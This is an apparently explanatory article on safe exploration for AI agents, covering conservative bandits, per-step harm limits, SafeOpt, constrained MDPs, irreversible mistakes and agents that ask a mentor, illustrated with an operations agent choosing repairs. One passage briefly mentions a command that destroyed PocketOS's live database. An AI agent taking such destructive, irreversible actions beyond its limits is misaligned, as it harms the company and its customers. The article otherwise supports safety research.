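1. calculates an upper and a lower bound for the average reward of each alternative,
2. picks the action with the highest upper bound,
3. estimates what its budget would be if it took that action, counting every alternative it has used at its lower bound, and
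4. takes the action if the estimate is zero or more, and the default action otherwise.

In the simplest version, the bounds lie √(2 ln(K s³/δ)/s) above and below an alternative's observed average, where K is the number of alternatives, s is the number of times the agent has tried this alternative, and δ is the accepted chance that any bound is ever wrong. The lower bound never goes below zero, the lowest possible average. The default needs no bounds because the agent already knows μ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every decision.

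As an action's lower bound rises, trying it uses less of the budget (here with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1):

| Lower bound of the action | Effect of one use on the estimated budget | Default actions needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 9 |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | 5 |
| 0.40 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.15 | 0 |

The agent also re-estimates how much of the budget its past trials used. If 100 trials of an action have raised its lower bound from 0 to 0.2, the estimated budget goes up by 20, which allows many more trials.

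This takes a long time. Suppose the operations agent has one alternative to its 70% default, an allowance of 10%, a δ of 1% and 200 memory failures to handle. After 20 trials of the alternative, the margin is still about 1.17, so the lower bound would be zero even if every trial had succeeded, and the upper bound would be above 0.7 even if every trial had failed. The agent therefore tries the alternative on every tenth job, 20 times in all, whatever the results.

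If the new repair never works, those trials lose 14 of the 140 jobs the default would have fixed, exactly the 10% allowed. Thompson sampling would lose just under three jobs. If the new repair works 80% of the time, the trials gain only two jobs. The constraint limits the agent's losses but doesn't improve how it selects trials, and over 200 jobs this version of the algorithm is a poor choice.

### What the limit costs

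Over a longer horizon it does much better. Wu and colleagues prove that over n decisions the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a factor that grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which a UCB rule without the constraint would also pay. The second is the cost of returning to the default to rebuild the budget. It is larger when there are more alternatives to test, and when the allowance αμ₀ that each default action contributes is smaller.

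The loss from the safety constraint is a separate term because exploration uses only a limited amount of the budget. An agent using a UCB rule takes an inferior action at most about 4L/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. Together, those choices reduce the budget by at most about 6L/Δ. Each default action adds αμ₀ to the budget, so after enough default actions the agent has the budget for all the exploration it needs.

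A naive method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, takes the default action until its budget covers the largest loss that a UCB rule could plausibly incur over the whole horizon, then runs the UCB rule without restriction. That loss is of order √(nK), and each default action adds αμ₀ to the budget, so building the budget takes about √(nK)/(αμ₀) decisions. If the default is much worse than the best action, each of those decisions adds to the regret, and the safety requirement multiplies the regret from learning by roughly 1/(αμ₀).

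With four alternatives, 10,000 decisions and αμ₀ = 0.05, the two terms in Conservative UCB's regret bound are 200 and 80, ignoring constants and logarithms. BudgetFirst would repeat the default action for 4,000 decisions before exploring. With a million decisions, the two terms become 2,000 and 80, and BudgetFirst would repeat the default action for 40,000 decisions.

Staying safe sacrifices even less reward when the default is nearly the best action, since the agent loses little whenever it falls back on it. The more detailed version of the bound multiplies the number of times the agent takes the default by the gap between the default and the best action.

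No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that meets the constraint, there is some set of average rewards for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8) × αμ₀) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)

where 16e + 8 is about 51. Apart from constants and the factor L, these are the same two terms as before. With four alternatives, 10,000 decisions and μ₀ = 0.5, the first is larger only when α is below about 0.6%. For an allowance as generous as 10%, the ordinary cost of learning sets the limit. The result also holds if the agent has to meet the constraint only at the end, so checking it at every step doesn't make the worst case fundamentally harder.

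The early steps matter in practice. Wu and colleagues simulated a default action with a mean reward of 0.5, one action with 0.6 and three with 0.4, averaging results over about 4,000 runs. With α at 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as an unconstrained UCB rule. A version that had to learn the default's mean reward did only slightly worse. Another method, Unbalanced MOSS, had very low regret, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds because its guarantee covers only the final total.

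### Learning from different kinds of job

Conservative UCB learns about each action separately and treats all decisions alike. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) let the agent use facts about each case, such as a job's size, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of those facts. The agent can then use a trial on one job to learn about other jobs and other repairs. It takes the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights that still fit the data.

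The constraint compares what the agent earns with what the default would have earned on the same cases, so a run of easy jobs doesn't allow extra exploration. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the agent falls back on the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs.

In simulations with 100 actions, the default was the tenth best. An unconstrained rule fell further below the default's performance than allowed in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the allowed shortfall was small. The constrained rule never did. It stayed with the default at first, and its regret per decision later approached the unconstrained rule's.

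### Why early versions were too cautious

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that conservative algorithms often stay with the default far longer than necessary. To find out why, they simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget, which no real agent has. Its regret was almost the same as that of an unconstrained UCB rule, so most of the added regret came from poor estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

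The new method differs from the earlier one in two ways. First, the agent estimates what it has earned from its actual total, minus a margin for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic figure for every past action. Good and bad luck partly cancel out in a total, so the margin can be smaller. Second, when the most promising action fails the safety test, the agent takes the most promising action that passes, and uses the default only if none of the passing actions looks better.

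They tested the changes on 70 simulated problems with ten actions, an allowance of 5% and a million decisions. In the problem where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage, the first change cut regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Another test used people's ratings of jokes to simulate a recommender for new users. In that test, the improved algorithm had less than half the regret of Kazerouni and colleagues' method.

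Garcelon and colleagues also let the agent meet the constraint only at checkpoints, since a manager may look at the results every few days. Suppose the operations agent has a checkpoint every 100 jobs. It can start with ten trials because, even if all ten fail, 90 default repairs will bring its expected total to 63 successful jobs, which is 90% of the default's 70. Under the original rule, the tenth trial would have to wait for the hundredth job. Early trials are more useful because the agent can apply what it learns to more jobs, though the company may get worse results at first.

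A different kind of excess caution appears when the agent is unsure how good the default is. The obvious safety test compares a pessimistic estimate of the new action with an optimistic estimate of the default. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that this can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose two repairs are identical and succeed somewhere between 40% and 80% of the time. With a 10% allowance, the obvious test gives

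0.4 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.32

and treats the second repair as a drain on the budget. But if the repairs are identical, using one in place of the other always adds at least 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. Cheng's method estimates the difference between the two actions directly. A further version also re-estimates the effect of earlier decisions as new data arrive.

Cheng simulated 200 decisions after 20 past observations, with an allowance of 5%. The table gives the share of decisions on which the agent fell back on the default:

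| Safety test | Past observations of varied actions | Past observations of the default only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88% | 94% |
| Direct estimate of the difference | 19% | 92% |
| Direct estimate, with past decisions re-estimated | 0.5% | 12% |

The right-hand column is closer to the situation of most companies, whose logs mainly cover what they already do. None of these constrained methods broke the limit in any run, but an unconstrained rule broke it in 16% of runs when the past data covered only the default. The simulation assumed that rewards are a weighted sum of known facts, with weights that never change.

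### Expected results and actual results

So far the constraint has applied to expected rewards, but a company depends on actual ones. Bad luck can push actual rewards below the required level even if the agent satisfies the constraint, and even if it never explores. For example, if the default works 70% of the time, an agent that always uses it has a 35% chance of fixing six or fewer of the first ten jobs, which is below 90% of the expected seven.

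Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, show when an agent can be certain of meeting the constraint on actual rewards. The default action must give a known, fixed reward, as a bank deposit does, or a reward within a known range above zero. The alternatives must never give a negative reward. Before each trial, their algorithm checks whether the total reward would stay above the limit if that trial gave nothing. If so, it can follow any ordinary bandit method. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

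With a default that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an allowance of 10%, the agent still has to take nine default actions before its first trial. But if that trial gives a reward of 1, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, and the agent can make at least two more trials immediately. Conservative UCB would still count that reward as zero. In simulations with 24 to 144 alternatives, Du and colleagues' method had lower regret than Conservative UCB, and they prove that the regret added by the safety constraint doesn't grow with the horizon.

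The operations agent can't have this guarantee, because its default sometimes scores zero. It has to accept either a small chance of breaking the limit or a looser limit.

Some agents receive comparisons instead of scores. For example, a writing assistant may show a user two drafts and learn only which one the user prefers. The agent can estimate the difference between two options from comparisons, but not how good either one is, so it can't add up its rewards in the usual way. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that if such an agent uses Kazerouni and colleagues' safety test unchanged, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

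Their solution scores each draft by its probability of beating the best one available, and the constraint counts only the better of the two drafts shown. When the budget runs out, the agent shows the default draft beside an uncertain one, so the user always has an acceptable choice and the agent keeps learning. It would learn nothing from showing the default twice. This works for drafts because the user can ignore the worse one. The operations agent can try two repairs and let the company keep the better result only if it works on copies of the live job.

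### When one action affects the next

All these methods assume that returning to the default earns the usual reward. But if the batch repair leaves behind temporary files that gradually fill the disk, the larger machine may fail more often too, and the agent can then no longer rely on the default to rebuild its budget.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the constraint to problems where actions change the agent's next situation, or state. An action can look safe based on its immediate reward but lead to a state where even the default performs badly. The paper's algorithm therefore tests a whole policy, a rule for what to do in each state, before using it. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the policy's long-run reward and subtracts an allowance for a bad starting state.

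With this protection, the time the agent spends on the default can grow with the square root of the horizon, whereas in a bandit problem it stays constant or grows logarithmically. The proof assumes that under every policy the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover mistakes the agent can't undo.

One experiment involved a warehouse with room for six items and uncertain demand. The default ordering policy earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible policy earned 0.603. The unconstrained algorithm broke the limit on many of the first 15,000 steps, while the conservative one never did. The conservative algorithm followed the default at first, then mixed in exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like the unconstrained algorithm.

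If every attempt starts from the same state and lasts a fixed time, the problem becomes much more like a bandit problem. The number of attempts in which the agent must use the default then grows only logarithmically. A company can get closer to these conditions by resetting the agent's working environment after every job, so that leftover files don't affect the next one.

### How well this fits deployed agents

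A conservative constraint suits the operations agent because its mistakes are small and repeatable. The company can state the limit in terms its managers understand, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which repairs are good. Cheng's method also allows the company to grant an opening reserve. A reserve of two failed jobs would let the agent make its first three trials at once, since each trial uses up 0.63 of a failed job.

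The default has to be good, and the company has to know how well it performs. Suppose growing data has reduced the larger machine's success rate from 70% to 50%, but the agent still uses the old figure. It may then reject a new repair that works 60% of the time, even though that repair is now better. If the agent underestimates the default, it can accept a worse action and break the limit without detecting it. And if the default drops one sale in a hundred while its jobs are marked successful, the constraint guarantees only 90% of a misleading score. A company should keep measuring the default after the agent starts to explore.

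A percentage limit also allows losses to grow with the number of jobs. The operations agent may lose 14 on 200 jobs and 1,400 on 20,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected loss to an amount that grows only logarithmically, and cites a 2025 result with a constant limit. The 2025 result needs a default that already tries every action occasionally, which a fixed repair policy doesn't do. *SHPRR* (2026) sets a fixed allowance for the actual shortfall in a test period and a maximum number of trials, and the agent recommends an action at the end. This is closer to how a company might approve a pilot.

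The calculations also need a limit on how bad a single result can be. If an unknown repair could lose the equivalent of 100 jobs every time, the operations agent would need 1,438 default repairs to cover one trial. If the loss had no limit, no number of default repairs would be enough. Rare losses are a different problem, because a limit on expected totals can make them look acceptable. The column repair with a 0.1% chance of losing the equivalent of 1,000 jobs has an expected reward of −0.17. Its default works 90% of the time, so with a 10% allowance, 11 default repairs would cover one use. Because the budget counts expected rewards, it would stay positive even if that use lost the company's sales figures.

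Even with bounded losses, a running total doesn't say who bears them. Suppose the operations agent has found a repair that works 80% of the time and has used it on 1,000 jobs. Compared with 90% of the default's 70%, it has built up a budget of

1,000 × (0.80 − 0.63) = 170

That would allow 269 failed jobs in a row, and all of them could belong to one customer. The agent would have stayed within its limit because other customers' jobs had gone well, but that customer would have gone months without a sales report.

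The company can reduce this problem by giving each customer a separate budget while the agent shares what it learns among them. A customer with one memory failure a month would then see at most one trial in the first ten months. A thousand such customers could still supply up to 1,000 trials in that time, likely more than the agent needs. The company can also cap how much budget the agent may save up, so that it can't save enough over a good year to perform disastrously for a week.

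Even with separate budgets, good results on a customer's routine jobs can offset a failure on an important one, such as a report for auditors. Preventing this requires a limit on each action, as in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), where every action must earn at least (1 − α) times the default's reward. The agent then can't use earlier gains to offset a trial that falls below that limit.

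## Can an agent explore under a limit that every action must respect?

A limit on each action applies no matter how well the agent has done before. Someone who took no paracetamol last week still can't safely take a week's worth today. If a card has a limit of $500 per purchase, its owner can't make a $600 purchase with it, even after spending nothing all month. A monthly budget of $5,000 would allow that purchase.

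If c is the limit, the rule is that

harm(a_t) ≤ c for every decision t

Suppose the per-step limit c is 5 and three actions do harm of 2, 2 and 8. The average is 4, which would satisfy a limit on the running total, but the last action exceeds the per-step limit by 3. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure violations by adding up only the excesses, so that actions below the limit can't cancel them out.

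When the limit is on the running total of harm, an agent can cause little harm early on to leave room for a trial that might go badly. It can't do this when every action must respect the limit, so it needs some evidence about an action's harm before trying it.

### Working outward from safe actions

The usual solution is to start with a few actions known to be safe and use them to put an upper bound on how harmful similar actions could be.

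Suppose the operations agent can choose how many batches of a job to run at once. Running more batches finishes the job sooner but slows down customers' payments, which use the same database. The company allows a payment delay of at most 5 seconds. It knows that running 10 batches delays payments by 2 seconds, and that each extra batch adds at most 1 second. The agent can safely try any number up to 13, which would delay payments by at most 5 seconds, but 14 might delay them by 6.

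The agent tries 13 and measures a delay of only 3 seconds. The gap between an action's harm and the limit is its slack, which is 2 seconds here, so the agent can now go up to 15. If each extra batch really adds a third of a second, it continues like this:

| Batches at once | Measured delay (seconds) | Slack (seconds) | Highest number now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 13 |
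| 13 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 15 |
| 15 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 16 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 17 |
| 17 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 17 |

The agent stops at 17 batches. Running 18 or 19 would also stay within the limit, but the agent can't rule out that the next batch would add a full second. If its measurements could be off by half a second, it would have to add half a second to every reading and would stop at 15.

The assumed maximum rise matters just as much. If the company knew that each batch adds at most half a second, the agent would reach 18 batches. But if a twelfth batch overloads the database and delays payments by 30 seconds, the assumption is false, and the agent breaks the limit the first time it tries 13.

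Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It requires a minimum reward instead of a maximum harm, but the reasoning is the same. Its statistical model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar actions have similar rewards and gives each action a range of plausible rewards. At each decision the agent

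1. updates these ranges with the latest result,
2. adds an action x′ to the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,
3. finds the safe actions that might be best and those that might help to extend the safe set, and
4. tries whichever of these it is most uncertain about.

Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible reward of x, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two actions, L is the most that the reward can change per unit of distance, and h is the minimum reward.

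An agent that always took the safe action with the highest plausible reward might never test a mediocre action at the edge of the safe set, even if much better actions lay just beyond it. When Sui and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable action than this simpler rule did.

They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every trial has an expected reward of at least the limit h, and the agent eventually finds an action whose expected reward is within ε of the best it can safely reach. The number of trials needed grows with the number of actions it can safely reach and is roughly proportional to 1/ε².

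Sui and colleagues also used real film ratings to simulate a recommender that had to avoid films a user would rate below average. For one user, the recommender started from "Return of the Jedi", which the user had given the top rating. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, beginning with "The Empire Strikes Back", all met the limit. An unconstrained UCB rule broke it on its fourth recommendation, "So I Married an Axe Murderer", which the user had rated below average. Across all users, SafeOpt very occasionally made an unsafe recommendation because real ratings don't fit the model perfectly.

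In the batch example, the reward is a finished job and the harm is a delayed payment, so the limit has to be on something other than the reward. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several separate limits of this kind.

### What the limit costs

With SafeOpt, an agent learns mainly about actions similar to the one it tries. It can learn faster if harm is a weighted sum of an action's features, such as the number of batches and the size of each, because any trial then helps it estimate the weights, and so the harm of every action. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this case. The agent in that paper first chooses at random from a small set of actions that are safe whatever the weights are. It then uses a UCB rule, but considers only actions that are safe under every set of weights that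 still fits the data.

How much the limit adds to an agent's regret depends on the slack, meaning how far the best safe action is from the limit. If there is some slack and the agent knows roughly how much, its regret over T decisions grows about as fast as √T, as it would without a limit. If there is no slack, or the agent doesn't know how much there is, the guarantee weakens to about T^(2/3). For a million decisions, that bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

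The larger figure comes from a trade-off. After m random trials, the agent's estimates are off by about 1/√m, so it has to stay about that far inside the limit. If the best action is on the limit, the agent loses about 1/√m on every later decision, and its total loss is roughly

m + T/√m

which is smallest when m is about T^(2/3). If the best action has slack Δ instead, about 1/Δ² random trials are enough to show that it is safe, and the extra loss then stops. Many deployed agents will face the harder case. If more batches always finish a job sooner, the best number is the highest that the payment limit allows.

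Amani and colleagues left open whether an agent could do better in the harder case. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes how to adapt its algorithm to their problem and get regret of order √T log T.

The slack at the starting point also affects how long the first phase of random trials must last. Suppose doing nothing causes no harm, so that its slack is the whole limit c. If c is small, the agent can try only very mild actions, whose small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. In the bound from Amani and colleagues, halving c can make this phase four times as long.

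Thompson sampling can work without the first phase. On its own it doesn't account for the size of a possible loss, but *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) restricts it to actions that pass the pessimistic safety test. The agent gets a noisy measurement of harm after each action, and its regret is of the same order as without a limit.

At first, the agent can take only a weaker version of the best action, like a low dose of the right drug. To make such actions look attractive often enough, the random draws must spread more widely than in ordinary Thompson sampling, by a factor of

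1 + 2M/C

where C is the slack of doing nothing and M is an upper bound on the reward or harm of any action. If M is 1, the factor is 3 when C is 1, 5 when C is 0.5, and 21 when C is 0.1. The regret bound grows roughly in proportion to this factor. In simulations of 10,000 decisions, the agent's regret was of the same order as that of a version that knew exactly which actions were safe.

Agents can also reduce this loss by sharing what they learn across related tasks, such as repairs for 100 customers with similar systems. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* assumes that each task's unknown weights are combinations of a few shared patterns. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two shared patterns, its regret bound is about 700 times smaller than for learning each task separately, ignoring constants.

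The agent in that paper starts by mixing the default action with a small random change. If the default earns 0.7, the company allows a 10% shortfall, and the random part could lose as much as 0.7, the agent can mix in 5%:

0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.63

Blending two actions works for a dose or a number of batches, but an agent can't run 95% of one command and 5% of another. The proof also assumes that the features of the agent's actions vary like random noise, which the paper calls restrictive once the agent starts choosing actions for their reward.

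### When one safe action leads to an unsafe one

In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent's actions change its state and have both a reward and a harm. The limit on harm can apply to the expected total over a whole task or to each step.

An action can be within the per-step limit and still lead to a violation later. Suppose the agent starts rebuilding a large table at 7 a.m., when there are few payments to delay. By 9 a.m., both finishing the rebuild and cancelling it would break the limit. Zuo and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if its own harm is within the limit and every state it could lead to still offers a safe action. They find these actions by working backward from the last step.

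*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead requires that the agent can probably get back to where it started whenever someone recalls it. The paper compares this to a skier avoiding a slope into a valley with no lift back up. A list of safe actions isn't enough, because an action may be safe once but not when repeated. For example, writing a temporary file that fills 1% of a disk is harmless the first time, but the disk has no room for the 101st file. The agent also needs to know the way back, since it can't use a route it doesn't know.

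Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a condition that is easier to compute but stricter, so it sometimes rules out safe exploration. They tested it in a simulation of a rover that spent 15,000 steps mapping part of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees.

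| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest rule more than doubled what the rover learned. The loosest rule produced the best map but allowed up to a 30% chance of losing the rover.

Later work combines SafeOpt's gradual expansion of the safe set with the ability to return. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the agent adds a state to its safe set only if it can reach that state and come back safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) does the same when the results of the agent's moves are partly random.

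### A few violations or none

Some methods allow violations while the agent learns, but make them rarer over time. The algorithm from Zuo and colleagues assumes that a safe policy exists, but doesn't need to be given one. Its total excess harm grows at most about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks. If the total were 10 after 100 tasks, it would be about 100 after 10,000, and the average per task would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Each violation still affects somebody, though that may be acceptable if the harm is only a slightly late report.

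An agent with no known safe action can't rule out violations, because even its first action might break the limit. Methods that allow no violations therefore start with an action or policy known to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and returns to it whenever a pessimistic estimate indicates danger. The paper proves that this method is safe throughout learning and tests it on real hardware.

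Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also guarantee, with high probability, that no policy the agent uses breaks the limit. The agent must know one policy with some slack, and how much harm that policy does. Suppose the limit is 5, the known policy does harm of 2, and a pessimistic estimate for a new policy is 8. The agent then uses the known policy with probability

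(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5

and the new one otherwise, which keeps the expected harm at 5 or below. As its estimates improve, it can use the new policy more often.

Slack matters here too, because the main term in the error bound grows with 1/slack². Halving the slack makes that term four times as large, and the agent may need 16 times as many attempts to bring it back down. If the agent knows a safe policy but not how much harm it causes, it can repeat that policy until it has measured the slack. If it doesn't know a safe policy, Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

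Avoiding violations can take many more attempts, even if only the agent's final policy must respect the limit. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an agent that may slightly exceed the limit needs about as many attempts as one with no limit. Allowing no excess multiplies that number by about H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in a task and ζ is the slack. For ten steps and a slack of 2, the factor is 25.

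"Zero violation" can also be a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because these limits usually apply to expected harm. In the example with a limit of 5, half of the attempts use a policy whose expected harm may be 8. Even a limit on each action's expected harm can allow a rare disaster. For example, a limit of five jobs would allow the risky column repair, because its expected loss is about one job.

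A company that needs every payment to arrive within 5 seconds could instead limit the probability that a payment takes longer. But to show with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1 in 1,000, the agent would need about 3,000 trials with no late payments.

### When the actions are commands or messages

Running 11 batches is clearly close to running 10, but it is much harder to say which commands are close. In a common delete command, one stray space can split a folder's name in two, and the computer deletes two different folders. A command to delete a disposable test volume would have looked almost the same as the one that destroyed PocketOS's live database. If closeness is measured by text, two close commands can differ enormously in harm, so there is no useful maximum rise in harm between them.

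A program can sometimes learn a better measure of distance. In the film experiment, Sui and colleagues described each film by 20 numbers calculated from users' ratings, so that films with similar numbers tended to get similar ratings. A company could try this with records of the harm that past commands did, but serious harm is rare, so the program would have few examples to learn from. Numbers that capture a command's meaning would not solve this, because "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" mean nearly the same thing but can differ greatly in the harm they do.

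Distance makes more sense when it measures the size of an action's effect. An agent that handles complaints can start with refunds of $5 and work up, because a mistaken refund loses no more than its amount. It can also send a new kind of message to ten customers before sending it to 100. Starting small is less reliable for deleting files, because the first ten may be worthless copies and the eleventh may be the only record of a day's sales.

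The agent also has to measure the harm accurately. If it misses the harm that one repair does, it will treat similar repairs as safe too.

Even with a good measure of distance, an agent may be unable to reach the best action. Suppose that running 20 to 39 batches delays payments by more than 5 seconds, but at 40 the system moves the work to a separate server and the delay falls to 1 second. An agent that starts at 10 will never get to 40. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same information could show such an action is safe, so they judge SafeOpt only against the best action it can reach. Language-model agents will often face gaps like this, because there may be no intermediate action between two repairs.

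An engineer can bridge the gap by testing 40 batches on a copy of the system and adding that setting to the agent's safe set. The company can also enforce the limit outside the agent by configuring the database to give it no more than a fifth of its capacity. Every repair then stays within that limit, including repairs unlike anything the agent has tried. But the limit protects only the database's capacity, and a repair that uses little of it can still overwrite the sales figures.

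## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

Suppose a repair has a 0.1% chance, each time the agent tries it, of destroying the only copy of the company's sales records. One trial will almost certainly be fine. But the chance of getting through 1,000 trials with the records intact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

If 100 companies let their agents explore like this, about 63 will lose their records. The agents may have found an excellent repair by then, but it can't restore the records.

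Most guarantees about exploration don't cover a loss that can't be undone. They apply when the agent can try everything and make up for its bad choices later. Even methods that limit the running total of losses need a bound on how bad a single result can be.

### Why the usual guarantees fail

An agent whose regret grows like √T loses about 1,000 over a million decisions. That is a very good result if the losses are late reports, but the company can't tolerate even one destroyed record.

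Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score each decision by the chance of avoiding irreparable harm, and multiply the scores instead of adding them. A thousand decisions that each score 0.999 have a nearly perfect average, but their product is the same 0.37. To keep the product close to 1, the agent has to keep its total lifetime risk small.

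Theorists usually avoid dealing with irrecoverable mistakes. Some assume that someone resets the agent after every attempt, and others that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, an agent that has destroyed the sales records can still score perfectly, because nothing it does now could restore them.

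Without an assumption of this kind, no algorithm can succeed in every case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

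Suppose the agent picks action A with probability p and action B otherwise. If A leads to Hell, the agent ends up there with probability p, and if B does, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more. So every algorithm has at least a 50% chance of losing almost everything in some world, and no method does better than a coin toss in the worst case. The agent can't use experience to avoid this, because it gets its first evidence by making the choice.

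The operations agent would face this problem if it had to free up disk space by deleting one of two storage volumes it couldn't tell apart, one full of old test files and the other holding the sales records. In practice, it could ask an engineer or leave both volumes alone. These options match the two solutions in the theory, which are getting information from someone who knows and taking a safe action.

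### Why thorough explorers come to harm

A weaker standard, called asymptotic optimality, is still too dangerous. It ignores past errors and requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent sure to meet this standard in every world a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to reach the states in which it could be destroyed. They call the second kind of agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can no longer get itself into danger has usually lost the ability to do much else.

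To prove this, suppose the agent tries a course of action 50 times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 51st attempt would have brought the highest possible reward forever. In that world the agent falls short of the best it could do, so it doesn't meet the standard. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so an agent that meets the standard has to keep trying every course of action forever. If one of them destroys the agent with probability ε each time, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

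The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. A similar theorem applies to a version of Thompson sampling for general worlds, which meets a slightly weaker form of the standard.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether they could fly if they jumped from high enough. They thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered them that they might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

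An agent that weighs the chance of success can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a known action always pays 0.5. Another action pays nothing at first but may begin to pay 1 at some unknown time, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the action still pays nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is down to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected score of at most 0.456, so the agent stops trying it. The paper calls this reasonable behaviour, even though the agent may miss a better action.

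The theorem concerns infinite time, so it doesn't predict when any particular agent will make a fatal mistake. But it does show that an agent can't be both certain to find the best action and safe in a world where mistakes can be fatal. A more modest goal is for the agent to do about as well as someone the company already trusts.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a person or system that the agent can ask what to do in its current situation. Asking came up earlier as an easy way to check a single action. In this theory, the agent relies on a mentor throughout its life, but it must need less and less help over time.

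The agent must also be able to apply the mentor's answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume that if an action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x adds at most L × d(x, x′) to the risk, where L is a constant and d is the distance between the two situations.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 short sections. Each section has its own right action, and knowing it for one section reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If an agent makes a million decisions and asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least nine out of ten sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. The risks add up to about 11, so its chance of survival is less than 1 in 50,000,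 although the mentor would certainly have survived. The 2024 paper proves more generally that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost sure to cause a catastrophe.

So the mentor's behaviour must also have enough of a pattern for an ordinary learning algorithm to pick it up from examples. Given that, the agent in the 2025 paper works as follows. At each step

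1. an ordinary learner proposes an action,
2. the agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action,
3. if even that situation is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do, and
4. otherwise it takes the proposed action, and occasionally asks anyway so that the learner can improve.

The learner keeps the agent's disagreements with the mentor rare, and the threshold limits how dangerous each one can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps in a world where one number describes each situation, the agent disagrees with the mentor about 32 times, and each disagreement adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The total added risk is at most about 3%.

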